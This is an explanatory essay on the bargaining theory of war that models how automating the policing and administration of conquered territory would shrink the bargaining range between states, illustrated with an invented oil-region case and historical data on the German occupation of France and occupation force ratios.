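# Falling occupation costs and the bargaining range in rationalist models of war

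## How the costs of war create room for a deal

The bargaining theory of war, a body of work in international relations, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, perhaps a province, an oilfield or a say over some policy, and they can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and destroys part of what both sides want, so some agreed division should leave both better off than war would. Scholars in this tradition ask why the two sides failed to agree on such a division. They begin with the costs of war, because these determine how much room there is for a deal.

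Some of the costs of war come after victory. A conqueror has to garrison the territory, administer it, suppress resistance and get some output from people who don't want to work for it. If machines come to do much of this policing, surveillance and administration, conquest may become less wasteful, and the room for a deal may shrink. How much that matters for war and peace depends on how the costs enter the theory.

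The theory is now the standard one in its field. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how it displaced an older view, in which a state went to war because it wanted something and expected victory to pay for itself. The analyst's job was then to find the motive. But motives are common and wars are rare. Once scholars counted all the pairs of states that could have fought, it turned out that most pairs, including some with real quarrels, had not. A quarrel is necessary for a war without being enough to explain one. (Lake is not a neutral witness to the change: he admits to having been an early convert, and he co-wrote the textbook that the essay cites as evidence of it.)

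### The puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) set out the problem in the form that later work adopted. Both sides know before a war starts that fighting will be costly. They could avoid those costs by agreeing in advance to the outcome the war would produce. For example, Iran and Iraq could have agreed in 1980 to the stalemate they reached after eight years of fighting and one to two million casualties, according to the count in the textbook chapter *Why Are There Wars?*

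Fearon argues that a war can be worth fighting compared with leaving things as they are and still be worse for both sides than some deal they could have signed. So he doesn't think the common explanation, that leaders go to war when they expect the gains to exceed the costs, shows why they fight instead of making a deal. He objects similarly to the argument that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. The lack of a government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would fight for something they could get through a deal with smaller losses.

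Two easier answers to the puzzle are that leaders may be irrational, or that they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. Fearon thinks both matter in practice but sets them aside because he wants to know whether war can happen between two states that each act as a single rational decision-maker.

### A hundred dollars and a war

His example needs only arithmetic. Two players have $100 to divide, and they may keep whatever split they agree on. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth this much to each player:

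0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

Neither player will accept less than $30. Together they need only $60 to do as well as they would in a war, and they have $100 to divide. Every whole-dollar split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. One player's share can range from $30 to $70 without making either player prefer war, and this $40 range equals the war's total cost.

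The general version sets the total value of the disputed good at 1. Call the two states A and B, let x be A's share in a peaceful settlement, and let p be the probability that A wins a war, in which case it takes everything. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A, and A will accept any x above that. For B, fighting is worth 1 − p − cB. A settlement leaves B with 1 − x, so B will accept as long as x stays below p + cB. Both sides prefer a deal to war whenever x lies between these limits:

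p − cA and p + cB

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. In the $100 example, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

Suppose now that A becomes stronger and its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, with costs unchanged. The range moves to between 0.5 and 0.9. A can expect better terms, but there is as much room for agreement as before. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. This is true only if both sides agree on the balance of power and expect it to last.

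The range also leaves open which deal the two sides will strike. A wide range is good for peace, but the weaker bargainer may get none of the benefit. In Fearon's simplest game, A takes what it wants and B can only accept or fight. If A knows B's costs, it will take exactly p + cB. In the $100 example, A gets $70 and B gets $30, which is what B could have expected from war. The two sides avoid fighting, and A keeps the entire saving.

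The terms cA and cB measure the cost of war relative to the value of winning, not the total money or lives lost. If the same two players, each with costs of $20, compete for $1,000 instead of $100, each values war at $480 and the range runs from $480 to $520. The range is still $40 wide, but its share of the prize has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04. A very destructive war can therefore have low costs in this sense if the prize is big enough, and two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs even if neither would suffer much damage.

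### What the result assumes

Fearon lists three conditions for the range to exist and considers none of them demanding.

There has to be one true probability that A would win, but the two sides may estimate it differently, and their disagreement can prevent a deal. If both players in the $100 game are certain of victory, each values war at $80, so no split can satisfy both. But they cannot both be right, and rational players should know it. The bargaining range still exists, and the true probability determines where it lies, but the players don't see it because they are too optimistic.

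The argument also assumes that states like a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. A leader who dislikes risk will accept less than half to avoid the toss, which widens the range further. If both leaders dislike risk, a range exists even when war has no costs. The assumption would fail for a leader who, like a compulsive gambler, was willing to keep risking his state and regime on bets he should expect to lose in the end. Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible case and doubts that there have been many.

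The disputed good must also be divisible enough for some feasible settlement to fall within the bargaining range. Even when a good seems indivisible, such as a throne or a shrine, states can offer money, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the two countries still went to war. Mafia bosses, who like states have no courts to turn to, have used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. Fearon concedes that territory became harder to trade once nationalism took hold, but he attributes this to domestic politics rather than to any change in the land itself.

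All three conditions assume that leaders are rational, and Lake and Wan see the main challenge to the theory today in this assumption. Some researchers have turned to the psychology of leaders. Others keep the rational framework and look at what the individual decision-maker stands to gain or lose, which may be quite different from what the country stands to gain or lose. The bargaining range therefore depends on the costs felt by the people who decide on war.

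### Why states miss the range

If a range exists, an explanation of war has to identify what keeps the two sides from settling inside it. Fearon finds two explanations that work for rational states. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other cannot take on trust, because bluffing can win better terms. One side may therefore demand more than the other will accept. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them would later have reason to break it and nobody could enforce it.

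Fearon's third explanation, which he found less convincing, was that if an issue could not be divided, there might be no settlement that both sides preferred to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that such a settlement exists even then. Suppose that a territory must go whole to A or whole to B, and that a war, which each side is equally likely to win, would destroy 40 percent of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to each side. If they toss a coin for the territory instead, each has the same chance of getting it as in the war, but the winner receives it undamaged, so the toss is worth 0.5 to each. Both sides therefore prefer the toss to war, even though the territory is not divided.

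The loser of the coin toss still has an army and may decide to fight after all. If both sides foresee this, the toss settles nothing. Powell compares it to arbitration in a contract dispute. Arbitration is cheaper than a lawsuit, so both parties should want it, but it is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway. The problem therefore lies in commitment rather than in the disputed good. He applies the same reasoning to leaders who like risk. A gambler should prefer a free lottery to an expensive one with the same odds, so a taste for risk does not eliminate the bargaining range either.

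Other scholars had argued that indivisible issues matter more than Fearon allowed, with sacred places as a leading example. Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some things than others, and claims only that indivisibility cannot by itself explain a war. This seems right for anyone who cares about the odds of getting the prize, but it is less persuasive for people who would think it a sin to stake a holy place on a coin toss, even a binding one. They may reject the toss whether or not its result could be enforced.

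### War as a wasted share

Powell also writes the cost of war in a form that suits questions about conquest. In place of a separate bill for each side, war destroys a share d of the disputed good, and the victor gets what is left. A's value for war is then p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). B will accept a settlement as long as its share, 1 − x, is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), and rearranging gives the upper limit on x. The bargaining range runs from

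p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d

and its width is simply d. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.4, it goes from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the $100 example.

When the sides are unequal, the two versions put the range in different places. Let A's chance of winning be 0.8. If each side loses a fixed 0.2 from fighting, as in Fearon's version, the range goes from 0.6 to 1. If the war destroys 0.4 of the prize, it goes from 0.48 to 0.88. The range is 0.4 wide in both versions, but in the second the loss falls on the winner, who will probably be A. A's expected loss is pd, or 0.32, and B's is (1 − p)d, or 0.08. A strong state considering conquest can therefore expect to bear most of the damage, because it will probably own the prize. This fits many wars of conquest, though it leaves out what the loser suffers beyond losing the prize.

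The waste may also depend on who wins. A might find it easy to run B's territory, while B would find A's ungovernable. Powell allows for this in a more general version, in which a share dA is destroyed if A wins and a share dB if B wins. The width of the range is then p × dA + (1 − p) × dB, the average of the two shares weighted by each side's chance of victory. The single d is a simplification for cases where the analysis does not concern this difference.

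### Fighting loss and occupation loss

Fearon's model ends when the winner of a war gets its favourite outcome, but real victors then have to maintain that outcome. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) tested the theory against the Iraq War of 2003 and criticised it for ignoring the costs of governing after the war, which he believes contributed to the conflict. His criticism concerns what scholars had included in the model. Governance costs can be added without changing the algebra, because d can cover any value that war wastes, before or after the surrender.

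It can therefore be split in two:

d = w + o

The fighting loss, w, is the share of the good's value lost to combat and destruction. The occupation loss, o, is the share the victor loses after winning, through garrisons, administration, resistance and output it cannot extract. The bargaining range has the same form as before, but its width is now w + o.

The model separates losses from fighting (w) from losses from occupation (o) because one can be large when the other is small. A short campaign against a weak army can have a small w but lead to an occupation that uses up most of what the victor hoped to gain. When an army shells a city to rubble and few people are left to govern, w is large and o is small. Better missiles mainly affect w, while better surveillance of a conquered population mainly affects o.

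The occupation loss o counts toward the waste of war only to the extent that a peaceful deal would have avoided it. Suppose that B hands over a hostile province to escape a war. A must still police the province, and it spends as much on policing after the treaty as it would have after a conquest. Because A bears that part of the cost either way, it does not widen the bargaining range. The occupation loss counts in full when the deal gives A something that requires no occupation, such as an annual payment, a share of oil revenue or a change of policy, while B's people go on governing themselves.

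### When attacking gets cheaper

Fearon's article treats a lower cost of attacking as one of several possible meanings of an offensive advantage. Another is that a state is more likely to win if it strikes first, which is much more dangerous. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks has a 75 percent chance of winning. Attacking is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either player. Each would need at least $55 to leave the other alone. Together they need $110, and there is only $100 to divide. An even split would still be better for both than a war, but the advantage of striking first creates a commitment problem, because neither could trust the other to respect the split.

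If the odds stay even but the attacker's cost falls from $20 to $5, attacking is worth $45 to either player. The range shrinks from $40 to $10, but an even split still gives each player more than attacking would, so neither has a reason to break it. Fearon suggests that when few agreements beat fighting, private information may be harder to overcome, and an issue that is awkward to divide is more likely to end in war. Lower costs for an attacker can therefore aggravate these other causes of war by narrowing the range, but they don't create a commitment problem by themselves.

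## An invented case: two states before and after control is automated

Suppose two states, A and B, share the income from an oil region on their common border. The region has its own government, and neither state keeps troops there. The oil earns the same amount every year, which we set to 1. Under an old treaty, A gets 0.45 of it and B gets 0.55. A is stronger and would win a war over the region with probability p = 0.6. The winner would take all the oil but would also have to remove the local government and rule people who want neither A nor B.

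The war would cost 0.10 of the region's value (the fighting loss, w), and ruling the region afterwards would cost the winner another 0.30 (the occupation loss, o). Garrisons account for 0.12 of the occupation loss and officials for 0.06. The other 0.12 is output that the winner never gets because workers strike, sabotage pipelines or leave. These numbers are illustrative, and real occupations have cost their victors very different shares.

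The total war loss, d, is 0.40, so by Powell's formula the bargaining range runs

from 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76

The treaty gives A 0.45, which lies inside this range, so neither state has a reason to attack. A may think its share is too small for a country of its strength, but it cannot credibly threaten a war that would leave it with 0.36.

### Both states automate

Now suppose that machines take over most of the policing, surveillance and administration that an occupier needs, and can run the wells too. The occupation loss falls from 0.30 to 0.03 for whichever state wins. Fighting costs as much as before, so d falls to 0.13 and the range becomes

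from 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.522 to 0.522 + 0.13 = 0.652

The bargaining range has narrowed by about two thirds, from 0.40 to 0.13. Even if occupation cost nothing, the range would still be 0.10 wide because of the cost of fighting.

To cut o tenfold, to 0.03, the occupier must be able to do without the population's labour as well as its obedience. If machines replaced the soldiers and officials but the oil still depended on unwilling workers, o would fall only to 0.12, and the range would run from 0.468 to 0.688.

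As d shrinks, both ends of the range move toward 0.6, A's chance of winning. When d was large, neither state would gain by attacking under any treaty that gave A between 0.36 and 0.76, so an old bargain could survive long after the balance of power had shifted. After automation, fairly small military changes are enough to reopen a treaty. Under a treaty that gives A exactly 0.60, A previously had no reason to fight for more even if it was certain to win, because victory was worth only 0.60. After automation a certain victory is worth 0.87, and A can credibly demand better terms once its chance of winning passes about 0.69. B can do so once A's chance drops below 0.54, where previously it would have had to drop below 0.33.

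### Only one state automates

The lower end of the range depends on what A would lose by ruling the region, and the upper end depends on what B would lose. If A automates control and B doesn't, only the lower end moves.

| Who has automated control | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| A only | 0.522 | 0.76 | 0.238 |
| B only | 0.36 | 0.652 | 0.292 |
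| Both | 0.522 | 0.652 | 0.13 |

When only A has automated control, war is worth 0.522 to A and the old treaty only 0.45, so A can credibly threaten to fight for a larger share. B can raise A's share to 0.522 and keep 0.478, or it can fight, which is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to B. B therefore concedes, losing 0.072 a year compared with the old treaty, and no war takes place.

Powell shows that this holds in general. When fighting is costly and both sides know the facts, the threatened state prefers to concede, however much it has to give up. The concession leaves A as well off as a war would, so everything the two sides save by not fighting goes to B. Here the saving is 0.238, the difference between 0.478 and 0.24. Cheaper occupation therefore first changes the terms of peace.

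A's minimum is 0.522, but if A can make a final demand that B must accept or fight over, it can ask for as much as 0.76. That gives B a reason to automate too. Automating would not lower A's minimum, but it would make victory worth more to B and reduce the most A can extract to 0.652. Both states therefore have good reasons to automate, and each one that does narrows the range further.

The result depends on the states being able to change the terms. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) begins with a model in which states cannot do this. Two states at peace always split the issues between them equally, and each can only keep the peace or attack. The model includes a number between 0 and 1 for how much the victor values ruling the loser's territory, which plays roughly the same role as 1 − o. Raising this number makes victory more valuable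 without changing the value of peace. In this model, lower occupation costs push states directly towards war because the threatened side cannot offer concessions.

Powell himself questions the conclusion that the threatened side gives way. If that conclusion were complete, Britain would have kept conceding to Hitler once it understood what he wanted. Instead, Britain made its concessions while it was unsure of his aims and became readier to fight as it grew surer of them. Powell takes this as a sign that wars can have a cause other than missing information, and he looks to commitment problems for that cause. A smaller d makes commitment problems worse as well, because a smaller shift in power is then enough to lead a declining state to attack.

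### When B cannot tell whether A has automated

B's concession also depends on B knowing that A's machines work. A may have tested them only on its own population, or in secret, and it would gain by pretending to have working machines even if it didn't. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the machines work. B can offer A 0.522, which A will accept whether or not they work, and keep 0.478. If B instead holds to the treaty, A will attack if its machines work and otherwise back down, leaving B with 0.55.

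If B has no machines itself, war is worth 0.24 to it, and standing firm is worth

0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.457

This is less than 0.478, so B concedes. If B has also automated, war is worth 0.348 to it, and standing firm is worth

0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.348 = 0.489

Now B takes the gamble, and the chance of war is 30 percent. B's doubts about A are the same in both calculations, but it takes the risk in the second because it would lose less by fighting. B will stand firm when it thinks the chance that A has automated is below about 23 percent if B has no machines, or below about 36 percent if it does. Fearon suggested that a narrower range would make private information harder to overcome, and this is one way that can happen.

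The example also suggests that automated control could create a worse private-information problem than tanks or aircraft do. Other governments can count tanks, but only an actual occupation would show whether a surveillance system can control a foreign population, and A itself may not know beforehand.

### A battle costs once, a garrison every year

Most of the change in the example comes from the occupation cost, o, which started at three times the war cost, w. It was that high partly because a state pays for a war once but pays for a garrison every year.

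A state's discount factor is the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's. At a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, and a constant yearly income that lasts for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 years' income today. Suppose the war over the oil region would destroy two years' income and do no lasting damage. Two years is 0.10 of 20, so the war costs as much as losing 0.10 of the income every year, and w in the example is therefore 0.10. A garrison and administration that absorb 0.30 of the income each year cost 0.30 × 20, or six years' income.

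The gap grows as states become more patient. In the repeated version of Fearon's model, a one-off war cost of c changes each year's terms by only c(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This effect shrinks toward zero as δ approaches 1, because the state spreads the cost of a single war over many years. An occupation cost of 0.30 a year stays the same however patient the state is.

| Discount factor | Fighting loss per year | Width before automation | Width after | Fall in width |
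|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 84% |

Automation removes 0.27 in every row. An impatient state, which cares mostly about the next few years, is deterred mainly by the war itself, and that deterrent remains after automation. A very patient state gives little weight to the war itself, so a deal appeals to it mostly because it avoids the expected burden of occupation.

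Common modelling choices hide this difference. Bressler and colleagues assume that states bear the costs of war forever, because otherwise the costs would stop mattering to very patient states. In Powell's repeated model, war destroys the same share of every year's income. This fits a war that kills a large part of the workforce or poisons the land, but it treats a short campaign like a permanent occupation.

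Real occupations don't always stay expensive either. Suppose resistance fades, so that ruling the region costs 0.30 in the first year and a tenth less in each year after that. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is equivalent to a steady annual loss of about 0.10, so the loss that machines could reduce is about a third as large. If building the machines takes one year's income, that adds 0.05 to the annual loss and raises o from 0.03 to 0.08. A patient state would still benefit, since it would be replacing a yearly cost of 0.30 with a single payment and a small running cost.

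### Land ceded by treaty also needs governing

A peaceful deal over the shared oil region requires no occupation. Suppose instead that the oil lies in a province that belongs wholly to B, and that A wants the land itself and would have to govern any part B ceded.

Let governing the land cost A the same 0.30 of its value in peace as after a war. A share x of the province is then worth only 0.70x to A. War is still worth 0.36 to it, so the smallest share it will accept solves

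0.70x = 0.36, which gives x = 0.514

After automation A keeps 0.97 of the value of any land it receives, and war is worth 0.522:

0.97x = 0.522, which gives x = 0.538

A's minimum demand rises by only 0.024, compared with 0.162 for the shared oil region. Automation has made conquered land more valuable to A, but it has raised the value of ceded land by nearly as much, so A's choice between war and a treaty has hardly changed.

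B doesn't need an occupation to hold its own province, so if it wins, it loses only the 0.10 from the fighting. War is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B, and it will cede up to 0.64 of the land. The bargaining range over land therefore shrinks from 0.126 to 0.102.

B could also keep the whole province and pay A a yearly sum. Before automation, A would accept as little as 0.36 and B would pay up to 0.64, a range of 0.28, which is more than twice the range for a land deal. After automation, A wants at least 0.522 and the range is only 0.118. Almost all of the narrowing is in deals that leave the people of the province under their own government. Those deals used to have a large advantage because they spared everyone the cost of foreign rule. When foreign rule costs little, A has little reason to prefer the money to the land.

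It is an extreme assumption that ceded land costs as much to govern as conquered land. Under a treaty, B's police and officials might help A govern, or guarantees to the inhabitants might make them less hostile. If ceded land costs half as much to govern as conquered land, A's minimum demand rises from 0.424 to 0.530. How far automation narrows the bargaining range for land therefore depends on how much easier ceded land is to govern than conquered land.

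### Deals that are costly to keep

There is little research on the cost of governing ceded land, but *Weak sovereignty and interstate war* (Wolford and Rider, 2024) models a related cost, that of enforcing a deal at home. A government wants to honour a deal with a foreign state, but its subjects, who might be smugglers, militants or its own army, do not. The foreign state proposes a division, and the government either fights or accepts. If it accepts, it decides how much to spend on enforcement, and its subjects then comply with the deal or violate it. The more the government has conceded, the more its subjects gain by violating the deal and the more it must spend to deter them.

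A militarily strong government can insist on terms that its subjects will tolerate, and then enforcement costs nothing. A weaker one accepts harsher terms, and the foreign state may have to soften them so that the government can afford to enforce the deal. If enforcement would cost more than a war, the foreign state prefers to fight. War can still be rational in this model even though both sides know all the relevant facts and the balance of power is stable.

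The model has an uncomfortable implication for automated control. In a new version of the shared oil region case, some of B's soldiers have relatives there and will raid the wells if A's share, x, is too large. Deterring them takes a penalty of 0.4x − 0.1, a formula that uses numbers from one of Wolford and Rider's illustrations. Each unit of penalty costs B two units to impose, and tolerating the raids would cost B even more.

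Before automation, A will settle for 0.36. The necessary penalty is 0.044, which reduces B's payoff by 0.088 and leaves it with 0.552. War is worth only 0.24 to B, so B does much better by keeping the peace. After both states automate their control of conquered land, A wants at least 0.522. The penalty rises to 0.109 and reduces B's payoff by 0.218, leaving it with only 0.260. Lower occupation costs also raise the value of war to B to 0.348, so B fights.

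This assumes that the machines help a state rule foreigners but not police its own soldiers. If they also halve the cost of enforcement at home, B pays 0.109, keeps 0.369 and accepts the deal. Whether automation makes this kind of war more likely therefore depends on where governments can use it. A state would be in a more dangerous position if its courts or voters forbade automated policing at home but its army could use it abroad.

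Wolford and Rider illustrate their model with two cases. In 1916 the Mexican government was fighting several rebellions and could not stop Pancho Villa from raiding Columbus, New Mexico, so American troops crossed the border to break up his forces. At the end of the Cold War, Western governments worried that Soviet soldiers in East Germany might refuse to go home. West Germany promised 12 billion marks for their housing in the Soviet Union, and the soldiers could exchange their nearly worthless East German savings for Western marks at two to one. The cases fit the model well, but Wolford and Rider chose them to show its usefulness, so they are much weaker evidence than a test would be. The model also leaves out A's cost of governing any land it gains, so it covers only part of the problem of ceded territory.

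### When losing becomes worse

The example so far assumes that the loser of the war loses only its share of the oil, which may be too optimistic if the conqueror has good machines. An occupier that depends on local workers, taxpayers and officials has to keep them alive and give them some reason to cooperate. If machines do the work, the population is only an expense, and the victor may find it cheaper to expel people or let them go hungry.

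Let L be this extra loss to the defeated side, measured in the same units as the oil. Each state suffers it only if it loses, so the value of war falls by (1 − p)L for A and by pL for B. These reductions add up to L, so the range widens from d to d + L. With both states automated and L = 0.3, war is worth 0.522 − 0.12 = 0.402 to A and 0.348 − 0.18 = 0.168 to B. The range runs from 0.402 to 0.832, and its width of 0.43 is slightly greater than before either state automated. The old treaty, which gives A 0.45, is inside the range again, so neither state would gain by attacking.

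This requires A to fear defeat too. If only A has the machines, only B faces the extra loss. A's minimum demand stays at 0.522, so it can still credibly threaten war over the treaty, while the most B will concede rises from 0.76 to 0.94. The bargaining range is very wide and war is less likely, but all the added deals are worse for B, which would accept them because it has more to lose from defeat.

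L also has to be a loss that benefits no one. If the victor expels people and moves its own citizens into their houses, part of what the loser suffers is a gain for the winner. If half of L goes to the winner, the bargaining range in the two-sided case is 0.28 wide instead of 0.43. L also counts only if peace would spare people that suffering, and the inhabitants of a province that B signs away could suffer just as badly under the treaty.

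Fearon argued in his 1995 article that some military technologies make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemates and small changes of territory rarer. Such an offensive advantage can widen the bargaining range, because war becomes riskier for states that care most about survival. Suppose that in the invented case the loser suffers the extra 0.3 only when its defeat is total. The expected extra loss from defeat is then 0.10 if a third of defeats are total, and 0.30 if all of them are.

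Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compares European wars from 1648 to 1789 with those from 1815 to 1914. Wars in the earlier period tended to drag on for years without decisive battles, which he takes as a sign that defenders had the advantage. Later wars tended to be short and decisive. The later period also had fewer wars, and they were on average less bloody, although the usual theory, that an advantage for attackers causes war, predicts more of them. Fearon argues that this is because eighteenth-century rulers could fight at the edges of their territory with little fear of losing the capital, whereas after Napoleon and the mass army, a ruler who went to war was more often risking his regime.

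This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two periods, which differed in many other ways. Fearon calls the overall record mixed. Neighbours fight more often than distant states, and the major powers have kept the peace since the arrival of nuclear weapons. Both facts fit the usual theory, since distance and nuclear weapons favour defenders. He also concedes that nineteenth-century leaders may have restrained one another through diplomacy because they understood what the new armies could do.

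His argument is also hard to apply to automated control because the rulers in his account feared for their own power, while the extra loss L would fall mainly on the population. If the rulers on both sides expect a comfortable exile after defeat, L is close to zero for them, and the bargaining range stays about 0.13 wide however badly the victor would treat everyone else.

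## Western Europe under Germany and the Persian Gulf oilfields: what occupation has cost

The invented case put the cost of ruling a hostile oil region at 0.30 of its value. Estimates for real places range from a large profit for Germany in occupying France between 1940 and 1944 to a cost of more than twice the value of the prize for a hypothetical American conquest of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas.

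### What Germany took from France

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The armistice left a French government in office at Vichy, under Marshal Philippe Pétain, and obliged it to pay for the occupation. Germany set the charge at 20 million Reichsmarks a day, or 400 million francs at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least half. According to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006), this was far more than the occupation cost. Germany used the surplus to buy French goods, but at first it could not spend the money as fast as it came in.

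France's payments to Germany were about 20 percent of French GDP in 1940, 37 percent in both 1941 and 1942, 56 percent in 1943 and 28 percent in 1944. The true shares were lower because official GDP leaves out a large black market, but the payments still totaled 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. By comparison, France paid the German Empire about 25 percent of one year's GDP after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. The historian Alan Milward estimated that the occupied countries together gave Germany 40 percent as much revenue as its own taxes did, and that 42 percent of this came from France. France alone therefore added about a sixth to what Germany raised from its own taxpayers, not counting the goods that German forces looted.

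Frenchmen did most of the work of collecting the money Germany demanded from France. Germany set the amount and let Vichy decide how to raise it. The Banque de France credited the money to a German account, and the treasury then sold bonds to the public to absorb the extra francs before they drove up prices. Taxes covered 30 percent of Vichy's spending, borrowing 36 percent and new money the rest. French officials froze wages, rationed raw materials and pressured the banks, which by the end of 1943 held 90 percent of their portfolios in short-term government bonds, up from a third in 1938.

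Vichy's ministers thought direct German administration would be worse, and they hoped for a good place in a Europe run by Germany. *Currying Maximum Favor* (Wilson Quarterly, 2008), which summarises the published version of the study, reports that the ministers handed over more money and labour than the armistice required. According to the summary, Occhino and his co-authors conclude that the payments were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact.

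Germany was less successful when it moved French workers to Germany. It already held about 950,000 French prisoners of war in 1941, and from February 1943 Vichy conscripted young men to join them in German factories. By that autumn 1.4 million French people were working in Germany, about a tenth of the French labour force. The draft drove many others into the resistance and took workers from French plants that were filling German orders. Albert Speer, the munitions minister, eventually protected workers in selected French plants from conscription because they were more useful to him there.

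### How much the occupation wasted

The cost of controlling France was small compared with what Germany took, but the French economy shrank badly. Occhino and colleagues report that real tax revenue hardly changed between 1938 and 1944, while its share of official GDP rose from 14 percent in 1938 to 25 percent in 1943. Recorded output must therefore have fallen by roughly 40 percent. Part of the lost output had moved to the black market, or to Germany with the workers. The political scientist Peter Liberman blamed the decline on shortages of raw materials rather than resistance.

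The occupation loss, o, includes output that the victor fails to extract. One crude way to estimate it is to compare what Germany got from France with what governments have raised for their own wars. France spent 251 percent of a year's pre-war GDP on the First World War, some of it borrowed abroad, and the United States spent 188 percent on the Second. Germany got 111 percent from France, which is 44 percent of the French figure and 59 percent of the American one. If those two figures show what France could have yielded, o was between 0.41 and 0.56.

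The wars differed in length, and loot and prisoners' labour would raise Germany's take, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They are consistent with Liberman's view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that it is conservative to count a conquered industrial country as worth half a committed ally. An occupation can be very profitable and still waste about half of what the territory could produce. Better surveillance would have recovered little of that half, since Vichy was already keeping order cheaply. To recover more, Germany would have needed more coal and other raw materials, and some way to run French factories without the workers it had taken away.

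### Ruthlessness and its limits

Liberman's book examined five occupations of industrial societies and concluded that resistance depends mainly on how ruthless the occupier is. A modern economy even helps the occupier, because people who no longer farm must work or starve. Most scholars had previously assumed that strikes, sabotage and uprisings would use up the gains from conquering a modern nation. The occupations that did pay poorly were Belgium in the First World War and the first months of the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, when German workers refused to cooperate. Liberman argued that the occupier had not been ruthless enough in either case.

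Liberman's accounts cover only what happens after the territory is taken. They leave out the cost of the war itself, economic sanctions and the rivals that conquest provokes, and he accepts that conquest usually doesn't pay once these are included. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review in Times Higher Education, emphasizes this point. Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to conflict with the much stronger United States, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO. Even a state with perfect machines for running conquered provinces would have to take such reactions into account.

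Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that the five cases are typical. An occupier can exploit only the countries it has conquered, and those that fall quickly may also be easier to hold. Germany defeated France in six weeks but never conquered Britain, which Brooks suspects would have been much harder to exploit. This makes it hard to estimate a general value of o from the French figures.

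He also disputes Liberman's claim that the Soviet empire was profitable. A RAND study put the empire's cost at up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of it going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier. Eastern Europe was fairly quiet, but the subsidies may have kept it that way. The occupation loss should include such subsidies as well as the cost of garrisons.

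Brooks mainly argues that rich economies have changed since 1945 in ways that leave a conqueror less to gain. An invader could once capture a country's whole car industry. Now engines and transmissions may be made in different countries, so the invader may capture only a transmission plant, whose customers will soon find a safer supplier. Firms share research with foreign partners, who can withdraw. Investors will not risk money on new ideas where a conqueror may confiscate the results. When Iraq seized Kuwait City in 1990, the banks had already moved their cash out electronically.

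Knowledge workers are also harder to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or idling, and close monitoring may make the engineer less inventive. Brooks offers these points as deductions and admits that none is decisive alone. No advanced economy of the kind he describes had been through a conquest that could test them.

Automation would weaken some of his points but not others. He argues that captured machinery is worth less without the people trained to run it, but that loss would matter less if the machinery ran itself. A factory without workers would still need imported parts, and the owners of a data centre could copy its software elsewhere and wipe the machines before the invader arrived.

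An earlier exchange dealt with control more directly. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, argued that an occupier of a modern economy would have to ban the computers and photocopiers on which it depended, because people could also use them to spread subversion. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and databases would help the police more than the rebels. Brooks, who disagrees with Liberman about much else, finds that reply persuasive. How far machines have replaced people in controlling Xinjiang, the West Bank and Gaza is a separate empirical question.

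### How many people it takes to hold a country

Where local officials will not do the work, the occupier has to send its own people. The best-known rule of thumb is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which argued that the force needed to protect and control a population grows with its size, regardless of the number of guerrillas. The paper compared forces in several places, counting soldiers and police together.

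| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Police in the United States | 2.3 |
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| Indian forces in Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

The number of security personnel an occupation needs varies widely. The United States policed its zone of Germany after 1945 about as lightly as it polices itself. At that ratio, a country of 40 million people, roughly the population of wartime France, needs 88,000 security personnel. At 20 per 1,000 people, it needs 800,000. The occupier does not have to supply them all. Police and special constables made up nearly two thirds of the force in Malaya, and Germany had the French police in France. The number of German soldiers in France overstates the size of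 the garrison, because many were there to fight Britain and later to defend against an Allied landing.

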